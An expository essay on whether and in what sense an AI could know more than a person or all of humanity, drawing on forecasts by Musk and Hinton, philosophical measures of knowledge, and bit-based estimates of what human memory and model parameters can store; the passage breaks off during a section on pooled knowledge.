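# What it would mean for an AI to know more than a person, or more than all of humanity

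## The claims and the terms needed to judge them

People who compare artificial intelligence (AI) with humans often say that an AI system knows more than any single person, or that one will soon know more than all of humanity combined. A system could know more than any one person and still know far less than humanity as a whole. People also confuse knowing a great deal with being intelligent. Two of the best-known claims, made by Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton, are about different things.

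### What Musk and Hinton said

At the World Economic Forum's Davos meeting in January 2026, Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, said there might be AI "smarter than any human by the end of this year", and by the end of 2027 at the latest, according to the Forum's transcript. He predicted AI "smarter than all of humanity collectively" by 2030 or 2031, three to five years later.

He has made versions of this forecast before and since. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, quotes one from April 2024, in which Musk expected AI smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. His forecast about all of humanity then concerned a different quantity, the total "sentient compute" of AI, which he thought would probably exceed that of all humans in five years. Computing power is how many operations a machine can perform, and a machine can have a lot of it and know very little. In July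 2026, according to Népszava's *Elon Musk* (2026), he again gave a figure of about five years, telling The Economist that AI would pass the whole intelligence of humanity in that time. The Hungarian newspaper counts knowledge, behaviour and culture as parts of that intelligence, though the list may be the newspaper's and not Musk's.

Musk's forecasts about individual ability have changed in wording as well as date. In August 2026 he wrote that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, excluding work that involves "shaping atoms". A month later, *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) reported that he expected AI to outperform humans in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of such forecasts, says that the 2024 prediction failed and that he twice offered Musk a million-dollar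 bet but got no reply. To settle such a bet, the two would first have to agree on a test, because "smarter than any one human" does not specify one.

Hinton, a computer scientist whose research on neural networks helped lay the ground for current AI, resigned from Google in May 2023 and gave a series of interviews. In one, he said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, knows "hundreds of times more" than any single human (Hamilton, 2023, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*). AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* quotes his reasoning at greater length. He estimated that a human brain has 100 trillion connections and a large language model has at most a trillion. If the model holds hundreds of times more knowledge in a hundredth of the connections, it stores tens of thousands of times more per connection, so he suggested that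 it may have "a much better learning algorithm than us". The argument depends on the amount of knowledge, for which Hinton gave neither a unit nor a count.

In a BBC interview the same week, Hinton said that GPT-4 "eclipses a person" in general knowledge by a long way, but that its reasoning was "not as good" and that, as far as he could tell, such systems were not yet more intelligent than us (reported in Taylor 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*). He expected that to change soon, but in May 2023 he thought a machine could know far more than a person without being more intelligent.

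Hinton qualified his claim in two later conversations. He told the podcaster Steven Bartlett in June 2025 that GPT-4 "knows thousands of times more than you do", according to a transcript from The Singju Post. That factor was about ten times the one he gave for the same model in 2023, which suggests a figure of speech more than an estimate. He also allowed that Bartlett's knowledge was better in a few areas. He told the television host Jon Stewart, in another transcript from The Singju Post, that a friend who knows a lot about some subject is probably "a bit better than the large language model" on it. So even on Hinton's account, the model knows more in total, but individual people know some things that it doesn't. Whether that amounts to "knowing more" depends on how one measures knowledge.

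In the conversation with Hinton, Bartlett suggested that AI would come to know everything humans know, and more, because it would learn new things. Hinton agreed that it would learn new things and added that it would find analogies "that people probably never saw".

| | Compared with one person | Compared with all of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Being smart | Musk: by the end of 2026 or 2027 | Musk: by 2030 or 2031 |
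| Knowing | Hinton: GPT-4, already in 2023 | Bartlett: at some future time, with Hinton partly agreeing |

Evidence for one of these four claims does not establish the others. A doctor may know more medicine than any colleague but less than the hospital's staff put together. The same doctor may also be worse at diagnosing patients than a colleague who knows less.

### Definitions of superhuman intelligence

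Writers on AI had definitions for the "smart" row of the table long before language models existed, and most of these require a machine to surpass an individual. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine would have to play chess better than the best player and diagnose illness better than the best physician, but the definition doesn't require it to beat a thousand physicians who share their notes.

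Good's definition became famous for the consequence he drew from it. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and Good predicted an "intelligence explosion". This inference needs more support if designing the machine takes a large team, because a machine that surpasses each engineer individually might not surpass the team. Running many copies of the machine would close that gap, and Hinton regards the ability to run many copies as the big difference between digital and biological systems.

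The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the vocabulary now in use. It defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest. "Humans" here could mean a typical person, the best person in each domain, or people working jointly. His earlier short essay of the same title (2009) is more definite, using "the best human brains" as the standard, which is close to Good's.

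The book goes on to distinguish three forms of superintelligence:

- **Speed.** Pablo, in *Speed superintelligence*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines this form, after Bostrom, as a system that has the abilities of a typical human mind and works much faster. The standard here is an individual, and only a typical one. Such a system need not grasp anything that an ordinary person could not, given enough time. It would get through the medical textbooks sooner.
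- **Collective.** This is a system of many smaller intellects which together do far better than "any current cognitive system" in a wide range of general fields, according to Leo and Pablo, in *Collective superintelligence*. Groups of people count among the systems to beat.
- **Quality.** Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, describe a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. The comparison is again with an individual mind.

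The definition of collective superintelligence comes closest to naming humanity. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, mentions companies, governments and academic fields as things one might regard as collective intelligences. The definition doesn't settle whether humanity as a whole is one too, but if it is, a collective superintelligence must outperform it. Bostrom also fixes the threshold at the level of the early twenty-first century. He remarks that present-day humanity could count as approaching superintelligence when measured against the people of the Pleistocene. Anyone who says that AI will exceed humanity therefore needs to give a date for both the AI and the humanity it is compared with.

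According to the reading-group guide, a quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot, but it need not be better or faster at the things humans already do. It might therefore surpass all of humanity by solving a problem that no one has managed to solve, yet handle a routine medical case worse than a family doctor.

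How much harder it is to beat a group than one person depends on the task. In the guide's example of finding a fact on the internet, someone who worked ten times as fast would take a tenth of the time, but ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit quicker than one. Groups gain more when their members bring different knowledge and approaches, which is usually the case when comparing how much they know.

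In interviews and the press, "superintelligence" is used both for AI that is smarter than one person and for AI that is smarter than all of humanity. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, sees AI starting to move toward superintelligence, which Kahn explains as AI smarter than all humans combined. Hinton explained it to Bartlett as AI that is "much smarter than you" and better at almost all things. Definitions of *human-level* AI can be ambiguous too. Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI company Google DeepMind, told a Davos audience that artificial general intelligence means a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, including those of the scientists and artists people most admire. No one person has all of those, so a system that only just met this standard would have a wider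 range of abilities than any person who ever lived, but it would not have shown that it could outdo people working together.

All these definitions concern intellectual performance, and none specifies an amount of knowledge, so we can infer little about how much an AI will know just from a forecast that it will reach superintelligence.

### What a language model is

GPT-4 and its successors are language models, meaning AI systems that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Such a system relies on an artificial neural network, which consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength, or weight. In training, the network receives the beginning of a passage and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual continuation and shifts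 the weights slightly to make the right fragment more probable. Hinton described one such shift to Bartlett as changing a connection from 2.4 "votes" to 2.5. The program repeats this process throughout the training text. To write, the finished model picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text, and predicts again. Developers usually train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it replies to a question instead of continuing it.

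The model stores what it has learned in its weights. It has no internal documents to consult, though many products now let a model search the web while it answers.

Hinton says a model can know so much because many copies of it can learn at once and share what they learn. A network's weights are numbers, so developers can run identical copies, give each one different text, and average the changes to their weights, so that every copy ends up with what each has learned. He compared this to 10,000 people who all know a thing as soon as one of them learns it. Humans pass on knowledge slowly because a sentence carries perhaps 100 bits of information, by his estimate, while the copies exchange trillions of bits a second.

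This is a good reason to expect a model to have broader knowledge than any one reader, but a much weaker reason to expect it to know more than all readers together, since people wrote most of the text that the copies learn from. To know more than humanity, a model would also have to work out things that nobody knew or had written down, and make up for whatever people know but have never written down.

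### What it means to know something

Philosophers have traditionally held that a person knows something when it is true, the person believes it, and the belief is well supported. A doctor who diagnoses measles after examining a child's rash and reading the laboratory result knows that the child has measles, if the diagnosis is correct. If the child has scarlet fever instead, the doctor does not know that it is measles, however confident the doctor is. A doctor who writes "measles" on the form while privately thinking it is something else does not know it either, because the belief is missing. A doctor who settles on measles by tossing a coin does not know it even if the child has measles, because the belief is not well supported.

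Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 that the three conditions together are not enough for knowledge. Suppose the laboratory mixed up two samples, so the positive result belongs to another child, but this child has measles anyway. The doctor's belief is true and well supported, but it is right by luck, and most philosophers would not call it knowledge. They have not agreed on what further condition is needed.

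Two of the conditions carry over to machines fairly easily. A false answer is not knowledge, however fluent it is, and neither is a lucky guess. A model that picks at random among four options will be right about a quarter of the time without knowing any of the answers. Philosophers dispute whether machines have beliefs at all, but researchers can test language models without settling that dispute, because the tests measure correct performance.

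The traditional definition of knowledge also covers only one fact at a time. It gives no rule for adding facts up, so a claim to know "hundreds of times more" needs a separate measure of how much is known.

### Recall, reasoning and skill

A correct performance can come about in several ways, and a good doctor needs all of them. The simplest is factual recall, which means giving a correct answer learned earlier, without looking it up. For example, a doctor hears that a child has a fever, a cough and small white spots inside the cheeks, and says "measles" because she remembers the spots from textbooks. A language model's answer can also be recall if it comes from the model's weights alone, but not if the model searched the web for it first.

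Reasoning ability is the ability to work out a correct answer one has not learned, using what one already knows or what the question supplies. Suppose a patient has a recurring fever, and the doctor can find no infection that explains it. The doctor notices that the fever began a week after the patient started a new medicine, went away when the tablets ran out, and came back with the next prescription. No textbook describes this patient, but the doctor can work out from the dates that the medicine is the likely cause.

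Practical skill is the ability to carry out a task, as opposed to describing how it is done. To set a broken wrist, the doctor pulls on the hand to draw the broken ends apart, presses the bone back into line, and holds it there with plaster. A student can recite these steps perfectly and still leave the wrist crooked, because one learns how hard to pull through practice. Philosophers distinguish between knowing *that* something is so and knowing *how* to do something.

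A system can be far ahead of people in one of these respects and behind in another. In 2023 Hinton judged GPT-4 to be well above a person in recall and below in reasoning. His judgment about reasoning soon became outdated. By January 2026, as Kahn noted, AI systems were already tackling unproved conjectures in mathematics. On skill, Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, said at Davos that AI systems could pass the bar exam and write code, but that there were still no domestic robots. Hinton told Bartlett that AI would take a long time to match people at physical manipulation, and recommended plumbing as a career. Musk is more optimistic and said at Davos that Tesla would probably be selling humanoid robots to the public by the end of 2027, but his August forecast of superhuman ability still excluded physical work.

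Some skills don't involve the hands, and these are easy to mistake for knowledge in Hinton's sense. When Bartlett asked where he still knew more than GPT-4, Hinton gave the example of interviewing chief executives, because GPT-4 would probably "do a worse job" of it. This example concerns performance in a live conversation. A model could list every rule of good interviewing and still interview poorly, just as the student can recite how to set a wrist without being able to set one.

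The line between recall and reasoning is harder to draw from outside, because the same answer can come from either. If the doctor with the feverish patient had read about an identical case the month before, the diagnosis would be recall. With a language model, the examiner rarely knows everything in the training text. Hinton once asked GPT-4, before it could search the web, why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It replied that the scales of time and energy are very different, but that a hotter heap generates heat faster and a bomb with more neutrons generates neutrons faster, so both are chain reactions. Hinton believes the model had grasped this analogy during training. If so, it was recalling something it had worked out earlier. It may instead have repeated a published comparison or reasoned out the answer on the spot, and the wording of the reply would be the same in all three cases.

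## Choosing a measure of how much is known

When Hinton said that GPT-4 knows hundreds of times more than any person, he compared two amounts without naming a unit. Knowledge has no accepted unit, and philosophers disagree about whether it could have one. The measures they have proposed sometimes rank the same two people differently, so anyone who says that an AI knows more has to choose among them.

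Some comparisons need no unit. One mineral is harder than another if it can scratch the other but cannot be scratched by it, and this test ranks minerals without assigning them amounts of hardness. The philosopher Nick Treanor draws this comparison in *The Measure of Knowledge* (2013) and asks only for a way to rank people by how much they know. A ranking would be enough to support "knows more", but Hinton's factor of hundreds also requires amounts.

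### Counting beliefs and truths

The most natural way to rank people by how much they know is to count either their true, well-supported beliefs or the propositions they know. A proposition is something a person can believe, such as that measles is infectious. Counting propositions suits AI better because it leaves open whether machines have beliefs, but Treanor's objections apply to both counts.

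One objection to counting is that the totals may be infinite. A doctor who knows that a child is four years old seems also to know that the child is not five, not six, and so on. On some theories of the mind, all of these are beliefs. Everyone would then have infinitely many, and the totals would be equal, because mathematicians treat two endless lists as the same size when they can pair off the items one by one. One might reply that a brain can hold only finitely many beliefs, but Treanor argues that counting would still fail for ignorance. There are infinitely many truths, so someone who has learned finitely many still lacks infinitely many, just as they did at the age of ten, and by this measure nobody would ever become less ignorant.

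Counting also requires a rule for where one belief ends and the next begins. Treanor quotes the philosopher Michael Williams, who believes that his dog is in the garden and asks whether he also believes that it is not in the house, not in the basement and not in Siberia. Those could count as four beliefs or one. It is also impossible to believe only that there is milk in the refrigerator, since understanding what milk and refrigerators are takes many other beliefs. David Lewis, another philosopher Treanor discusses, compared belief to a map. A scrap cut out to show only that one district lies east of another will also show something of their shapes and the border between them.

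The number of sentences in a text is the wrong measure of how much truth it contains. Treanor's *Truth and Epistemic Value* compares the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* with a 37-sentence tourist pamphlet about a ruined Scottish castle. If a publisher printed the whole encyclopaedia as one sentence, the pamphlet would have 37 times as many sentences but not 37 times as much truth.

Some early twentieth-century philosophers, including Ludwig Wittgenstein and Bertrand Russell, hoped to break every statement down into the simplest possible truths. "Francis is a bachelor" would become "Francis is adult", "Francis is male" and "Francis is unmarried", and each of these would break down further. If this process ended, we could count the truths that remained. Treanor doubts that it ends. For example, the pamphlet describes the castle as sandstone but doesn't contain, even implicitly, a full account of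 what sandstone is.

Even if we could count truths, they might not all be the same size. Treanor imagines two brilliant people, Smith and Jones. Smith travels the world and learns everything in the encyclopaedia. Jones spends his life in a windowless room, repeatedly pulling out a tape measure and memorising each reading. Jones learns as many truths as Smith but remains almost wholly ignorant.

The same thing can happen within one subject. In Treanor (2019), *Perspectivalism about knowledge and error*, Charlie knows that Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland, that it grew up around a castle, and that about half a million people live there. Zachary knows just as many truths about the city, but his are truths such as that Socrates never visited it, that it would not fit on the head of a pin, and that it is not the number 5. A computer program could print millions of truths like Zachary's in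 a minute. If counting truths were the right measure, that program would know more about Edinburgh than anyone who lives there.

Treanor argues that Charlie knows more than Zachary about what the city is like, in reply to the possible objection that Charlie's truths are only more useful or more interesting. Anything that fitted Charlie's description would have to resemble Edinburgh closely, whereas a distant galaxy fits Zachary's. Someone who wants Charlie's truths therefore still wants more truth, just as gold miners who prefer nuggets to dust still want gold.

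### Distance and similarity

If truths differ in size, a measure of knowledge has to reflect how much each one contributes. Treanor considers a measure based on how far possible worlds, or complete ways that things might have been, are from the real one. Someone who knows very little can't rule out many possible worlds, including some very unlike the real one. Learning rules some of them out. The measure compares the most remote world that each person's knowledge still allows. On this measure, the person whose most remote world is closer to reality knows more.

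This gives sensible results for some truths of unequal size. A world without electrons is very different from ours, so learning that electrons exist brings the most remote world much closer, whereas learning that a shirt has an even number of threads brings it only slightly closer.

But Treanor rejects the distance measure. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so learning one rules out no worlds and, on this measure, adds no knowledge. An AI that proved a theorem no human had proved would know no more than before. People would also gain no knowledge by learning what follows from things they already know. If the facts about the smallest particles determine all of chemistry and biology, someone who knew those facts could learn both sciences without knowing any more. Finally, nobody has explained what the distance between two worlds is, except by saying that close worlds are similar.

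Treanor therefore proposes to measure knowledge directly by similarity. A person's knowledge amounts to a picture of the world, and the more closely the world resembles the picture, the more the person knows. The picture may be incomplete, just as a portrait of Genghis Khan leaves out the year of his birth, yet we can still ask how closely it resembles him. Because the picture may be incomplete, learning a new theorem or a fact of chemistry can improve it.

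To show that similarity can't be measured by counting shared properties, Treanor imagines two AI devices that each try to build a copy of an apple. One makes a copy that a team of scientists could barely tell from the original, and the other makes one with pebbly skin and the density of foam. The better copy doesn't share a greater number of properties with the apple, because any two objects share infinitely many. An apple and Mount Everest, for example, are both smaller than a galaxy, smaller than two galaxies, and so on. The better copy is more similar because some properties matter more than others to how alike two things are.

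It is hard to say which properties are important. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that a property's importance changes with context and with people's interests. A botanist might say that two apples are alike because they come from the same variety of tree, and a grocer because they weigh the same. If Goodman is right, then how much someone knows depends on who is asking, and two people could disagree about whether an AI knows more than a doctor without either being mistaken. Treanor admits that this is a serious problem, and hopes to solve it by arguing that some properties are more important by nature. Electrons would resemble one another in having negative charge even if no one existed to care about it.

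We could at least base a contest, such as a game of chess, on I.J. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. We can't do this with the similarity measure, because Treanor gives no procedure for calculating how closely a picture of the world fits. The measure explains why Smith knows more than Jones when that is already obvious, but it can't determine who knows more when two people know similar amounts.

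### Measuring knowledge about a question

In a 2022 reply to Treanor, the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote proposed a new way to measure how much a person knows about a question, which is to count the possible answers that their knowledge rules out. Habgood-Coote starts with a question because we usually compare what people know about something in particular.

Suppose the question is who came to a party, and only Ann and Ben could have come. A complete answer states, for each possible guest, whether that guest came. There are four: both came, only Ann came, only Ben came, or nobody came. Exactly one of these is true. Someone who knows nothing about the party cannot rule out any of them, and someone who knows the full answer can rule out the other three. Other people fall in between:

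| What the person knows | Complete answers ruled out | Answers left |
|---|---|---|
| If Ann came, Ben came too | Only Ann came | 3 |
| Ann came | Only Ben came; nobody came | 2 |
| Ann and Ben both came | Only Ann came; only Ben came; nobody came | 1 |

One person knows more than another about the question if her knowledge rules out more of the complete answers.

This deals with much of what troubled Treanor about counting. The question of who came to the party has four complete answers, so the totals are finite, and the question determines where one answer ends and another begins. Truths can also count for different amounts: "Ann came" rules out two answers, and "if Ann came, Ben came too" rules out only one. Jones's tape-measure readings rule out none.

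Habgood-Coote's measure has trouble with some questions. If a question has only two answers, such as whether a theory of physics is correct, two people who are unsure both rule out nothing, even if one has studied the evidence for decades. To compare them, we have to ask a more detailed question, such as what the best evidence for the theory is. If a question has infinitely many complete answers, as there may be when we ask which points in space contain an electron, a single fact can rule out infinitely many of them. Habgood-Coote suggests counting the points that each person knows about instead, and accepts that this is a makeshift solution.

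The measure also doesn't compare the importance of different questions. If one person knows a great deal about the contestants on a television show and another knows a great deal about fundamental physics, the method gives no reason to rank one above the other. Treanor wanted a measure that would rank them. Habgood-Coote leaves the choice of question to whoever makes the comparison, so much of the disagreement about who knows more becomes disagreement about which questions to ask.

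### Whether the claim needs a subject

On this view, "the AI knows more than the doctor" is incomplete until someone names a subject. If we ask which diseases can cause white spots inside the cheeks, the AI may rule out more wrong answers. If we ask what is wrong with a child the doctor has just examined, the doctor will probably rule out more, unless she has told the AI what she saw.

Habgood-Coote points out that this is how people usually talk. If somebody tells you out of the blue that Dorcas knows more than Xenia, you would naturally ask "about what?" In a conversation about training for a marathon, "Lizzie knows much more than Rich does" sounds normal because the subject is clear. When people say that AI knows more than we do, they often aren't discussing a particular subject.

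Treanor argues that we can compare how much people know without specifying a subject. If one person learns exactly what is in the castle pamphlet and another learns exactly what is in the encyclopaedia, the second plainly learns more, even though the encyclopaedia has no entry on the castle. Treanor admits that we may have no idea whether a topologist or a set theorist knows more mathematics. But a set theorist certainly knows more about set theory than most of us know about topology, so we can compare knowledge of different subjects at least sometimes. And if one of two ordinary people suffered brain damage and could remember only their home town, the other would clearly know more overall. Treanor concludes that there is probably an answer in the close cases too, even though we can't see it.

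The examples are convincing when the gap is enormous, but they don't show that close cases have an answer. We can tell whether a man is bald if he has no hair or a full head of it, yet there may be no fact about some of the men in between. The encyclopaedia answers more questions than the pamphlet on almost any reasonable list, so the choice of list hardly matters. When we compare two mathematicians, the result depends on how many of the questions are about topology.

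If an AI does better than a given person on nearly every subject, we can say that it knows more than that person without naming a subject. Otherwise, anyone making the claim should name the subject or explain how to weigh subjects against each other. An AI is much less likely to do better than all of humanity on nearly every subject, since almost every subject has people who have spent their lives on it.

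In practice, researchers compare systems with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The benchmark determines which subjects are compared and how much weight each one gets. Every question usually earns one point, so a test with 500 questions on medicine and 50 on law gives medicine ten times the weight of law.

### Bits

Counting the answers that someone rules out ranks people well, but it is a poor measure of how many *times* more one person knows than another. Suppose that ten people could have come to the party. Each either came or didn't, so there are 1,024 complete answers to the question of who came. Someone who knows only that Ann came rules out 512 of them. Someone who knows whether each of the ten came rules out 1,023, just under twice as many. Habgood-Coote allows that each answer ruled out may not add the same amount of knowledge.

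Information theory, the mathematics of measuring messages, avoids this by counting halvings. Each time someone's knowledge halves the number of equally likely answers, it adds one bit of information. If the person starts with *N* equally likely answers and narrows them down to *M*, they gain log₂(*N*/*M*) bits. Knowing that Ann came gives log₂(1,024/512) = 1 bit, and knowing about all ten guests gives log₂(1,024/1) = 10 bits. By this measure, the second person has ten times as much information as the first, which is what we would expect.

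Bits even allow comparisons between different questions. Habgood-Coote gives the case of someone who can rule out three of the four answers to one question and 16 of the 64 answers to another. She has 2 bits of information on the first question, to which she knows the whole answer, and about 0.4 bits on the second, although she would seem to know more about the second if we counted the answers she can rule out.

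Bits therefore seem to be the unit that Hinton's claim lacked. Researchers have estimated how many bits a person remembers and how many a language model can store.

### How many bits a person remembers

The best-known estimate for people is the psychologist Thomas Landauer's, published in 1986. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and short passages of music, then took tests minutes or days later. The tests often used multiple-choice questions, which even a vague memory would help to answer. People who had never seen the material often took the same tests, to show how many answers could be guessed. Landauer converted the improvement over guessing into bits and divided by the time people had spent on the material.

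People remembered about two bits per second, whatever the material. Over a lifetime, that comes to somewhat more than a billion bits, or a few hundred megabytes. Seventy years with 16 waking hours a day contain about 1.5 billion seconds, which at two bits per second makes 3 billion bits. A billion is therefore a round figure, and Merkle considers the estimate accurate only to within a factor of about ten.

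Other studies of behaviour also give small numbers. Mollica and Piantadosi's *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (2019) estimates that an English-speaking adult has learned 12.5 million bits about the language, mostly the meanings of words, which is about one per cent of Landauer's total. It also reports that Landauer tried several other methods, including an estimate of how many dictionary words Stanford students knew, and that all of them gave around a billion bits. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) puts the information rate of human behaviour at about ten bits per second. A fast typist, for example, makes ten keystrokes a second, and each letter of English carries only about one bit because the letters before it make it fairly predictable. Even if people remembered everything at that rate, they would store only about 15 billion bits in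 a lifetime.

Estimates based on brain anatomy are far larger. *Artificial Stupidity*, a paper about giving machines human limits, starts from the same count as Hinton, about 100 trillion connections, or synapses. At one bit per synapse, the brain could store 100 trillion bits, 100,000 times Landauer's figure. Merkle distrusts such estimates because the brain is highly redundant, and the existence of a synapse does not show that it adds to memory.

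The two kinds of estimate also measure different things. The synapse count is a guess at how much a brain could hold, while Landauer measured how much people retain. He made this distinction in the title of a follow-up, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (Landauer, 1988).

### How many bits a model can store

Developers give a model's size as its number of parameters, most of which are connection weights. To find out how much knowledge each parameter can hold, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a date and city of birth, a university, a subject of study, an employer, and the city where the person worked.

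The researchers generated the biographies by drawing each fact at random from a list, so they could calculate exactly how much information there was to learn. A birth city, drawn from 200 possibilities, contains log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. A birth date, with 67,200 possibilities, contains 16 bits. The city where the person works adds nothing, because the employer determines it. Excluding the name and the pronoun, a whole biography contains about 47 bits.

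Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of different sizes on different numbers of biographies and found that a model can store about 2 bits per parameter. The models could also answer questions such as when a person was born, so they had not merely memorised the wording. At this rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which the researchers estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

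A model reaches 2 bits per parameter only if it is trained on each fact about 1,000 times, whether or not the wording varies. With 100 repetitions, the figure drops to 1 bit. It drops much further if most of the training text is junk. With seven times as much junk as useful text, and 100 repetitions of each useful fact, a model stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. Marking the useful text with a special label raised that to half.

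Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, obtained a higher figure by training models on random strings. Such strings have no pattern, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. Each string had 64 symbols, each chosen from 2,048 possibilities, which comes to 11 bits per symbol and 704 bits per string. After training, the researchers calculated how many bits were still needed to write down the strings using the model. The reduction from the original number of bits was the amount the model had memorised. As the number of strings increased, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

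The result depends on the type of model and on the task. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines these two studies into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only 0.78 bits per parameter in another family of models, which had to memorise random labels. Also, the models that Morris and colleagues filled with random strings had at most 20 million parameters. Applying their figure to a model with a trillion parameters assumes that it holds at 50,000 times the size.

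### One model against eight billion people

We can use these figures to try to quantify Hinton's claim. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion connections, his upper limit in 2023, can store 2 trillion bits. Dividing by Landauer's billion bits per person gives 2,000, so the model can store as much as 2,000 people remember.

This is close to the "thousands of times" that Hinton mentioned in 2025, but it compares what a model can store with what a person actually retains. If we use the brain's capacity instead, at one bit for each of 100 trillion synapses, the result reverses, and one brain can store 50 times as much as the model.

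The comparison with humanity turns out differently, even on Landauer's low figure. Divided among 8 billion people, the model's 2 trillion bits come to 250 bits each. If people remember, on average, more than 250 bits that nobody else remembers and that one could not work out from what others remember, those private memories alone add up to more than the model can store.

Two hundred and fifty bits is only a four-millionth of what Landauer thinks a person remembers, and at two bits per second it takes about two minutes to acquire. It is about as much information as five of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies contain. People remember private conversations, the insides of their cupboards, and what they saw on walks alone, so it is hard to believe that the average person has less than this. Using the higher figure of 3.6 bits per parameter raises the threshold only to 450 bits. A model with 100 trillion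 parameters, at 2 bits each, would raise it to 25,000 bits, or about three and a half hours of remembering.

So humanity very probably stores more than a trillion-parameter model can. But its lead comes largely from facts like the contents of cupboards, which are close to the tape-measure readings that left Jones so ignorant. This measure counts a bit of private trivia as much as a bit of medicine. If we asked instead who knew more about a particular subject, such as the treatment of measles, most people's private memories would not count, and the 250-bit calculation would not help us answer.

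### Why storage capacity is not knowledge

Capacity limits how much a system can store, but we can't tell from it whether the system has stored anything, or whether what it has stored is any good. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters, and 100 passes through the data, to memorise every fact in the public database Wikidata. A model of the same size trained on other data would have the same capacity but might know few of those facts.

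Knowledge must also be true, but a falsehood takes as much space to store as a truth. The biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li used were fictional, and the strings that Morris and colleagues used were meaningless. This helped both experiments measure storage well, but a model full of random strings knows nothing about the world. Likewise, a doctor who remembers the wrong dose has stored as many bits as a colleague who remembers the right one.

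The number of bits in a fact depends on how many alternatives there were, which has little to do with how much we learn from it. If a child has one of eight equally likely diseases, the correct diagnosis contains 3 bits, while a random ten-digit telephone number contains about 33. Measured in bits, someone who memorises the number learns about eleven times as much as the doctor who makes the diagnosis. Treanor's objection that truths differ in size therefore applies to bits too.

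Measuring knowledge in bits also undervalues understanding. Morris and colleagues give the example of 2 to the power of 100. A model could memorise the 31-digit answer, or it could learn to multiply and work it out. The ability to multiply takes a fixed amount of storage but lets the model solve endlessly many other multiplications. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text instead of random strings, the models memorised individual passages until they ran out of room, then began to rely more on general patterns. By the end, they had memorised less of each passage and were better at predicting unseen text.

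These figures also leave out practical skill. Merkle notes that Landauer did not measure how many bits it takes to learn to ride a bicycle, and the biographies experiment does not show how well a model would interview a chief executive. Treanor considers measuring knowledge by what it enables someone to do, which would include skill, and finds the same problem again. The person who has read the encyclopaedia can do more than the person who has read the pamphlet, but to say how much more, we would have to decide where one ability ends and the next begins.

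## Defining what humanity knows

Even with an agreed measure of knowledge, comparing an AI with all of humanity requires deciding what counts as humanity's knowledge. It could be what everyone knows, what at least one person knows, what people could work out by combining everything they know, or what a competent searcher could find in the public record. These differ so much in size that an AI could far exceed one and fall far short of another.

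### Four candidates

Suppose a hospital patient suddenly has trouble breathing. The pharmacist knows that every tablet in batch 12 contains peanut oil, the nurse knows that the patient took a tablet from batch 12, and the doctor knows that the patient is allergic to peanut oil. They haven't spoken to one another, so none of them knows that the patient has swallowed something he is allergic to, but they could work it out by combining what they know.

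| Candidate | What belongs to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What everyone knows | Facts that every member of the group knows | The patient has trouble breathing |
| The union | Facts that at least one member knows | Batch 12 contains peanut oil |
| Pooled knowledge | Everything that follows from what the members know when they put it together | The patient has swallowed something he is allergic to |
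| The public record | What experts have published and accept, and others can find | Food allergies can cause trouble breathing |

The set of facts that everyone knows is close to empty, because it excludes any fact that even one person doesn't know, and humanity includes newborn babies. Counting only adults doesn't help much, since they don't even share a language. An AI that knew more than this would have achieved very little.

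The union of what every person knows is very probably more than a trillion-parameter model can store, even counting only private memories and using Landauer's low estimate of human memory.

Logicians call pooled knowledge "distributed knowledge", and Liang and Wáng (2024), in *Field Knowledge as a Dual to Distributed Knowledge*, point out that it is more than the union of what each member knows. Before the votes in an election are counted, for example, each voter knows only their own vote, and nobody knows who has won. But the result follows from what the voters know together, so it is already part of their pooled knowledge. A machine that counted the ballots would know something that no human knew, but nothing beyond that pool.

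Anything that every person knows is in the union, and anything in the union is in the pool. The public record doesn't fit into this order because it leaves out some facts that are in the union, such as what people have in their cupboards, and includes some that aren't, such as results that no living person remembers.

People who make claims about what humanity knows rarely say which of these definitions they mean. When Bartlett suggested to Hinton that AI would come to know everything humans know, and more, he probably meant the union of what individual people know.

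### Pooled knowledge as a set of possible worlds

Logicians define pooled knowledge using the possible worlds that Treanor considered for his distance measure. Let *P*(*a*) be the set of worlds that person *a*'s knowledge does not rule out. Then *a* knows a statement if it is true in every world in *P*(*a*).

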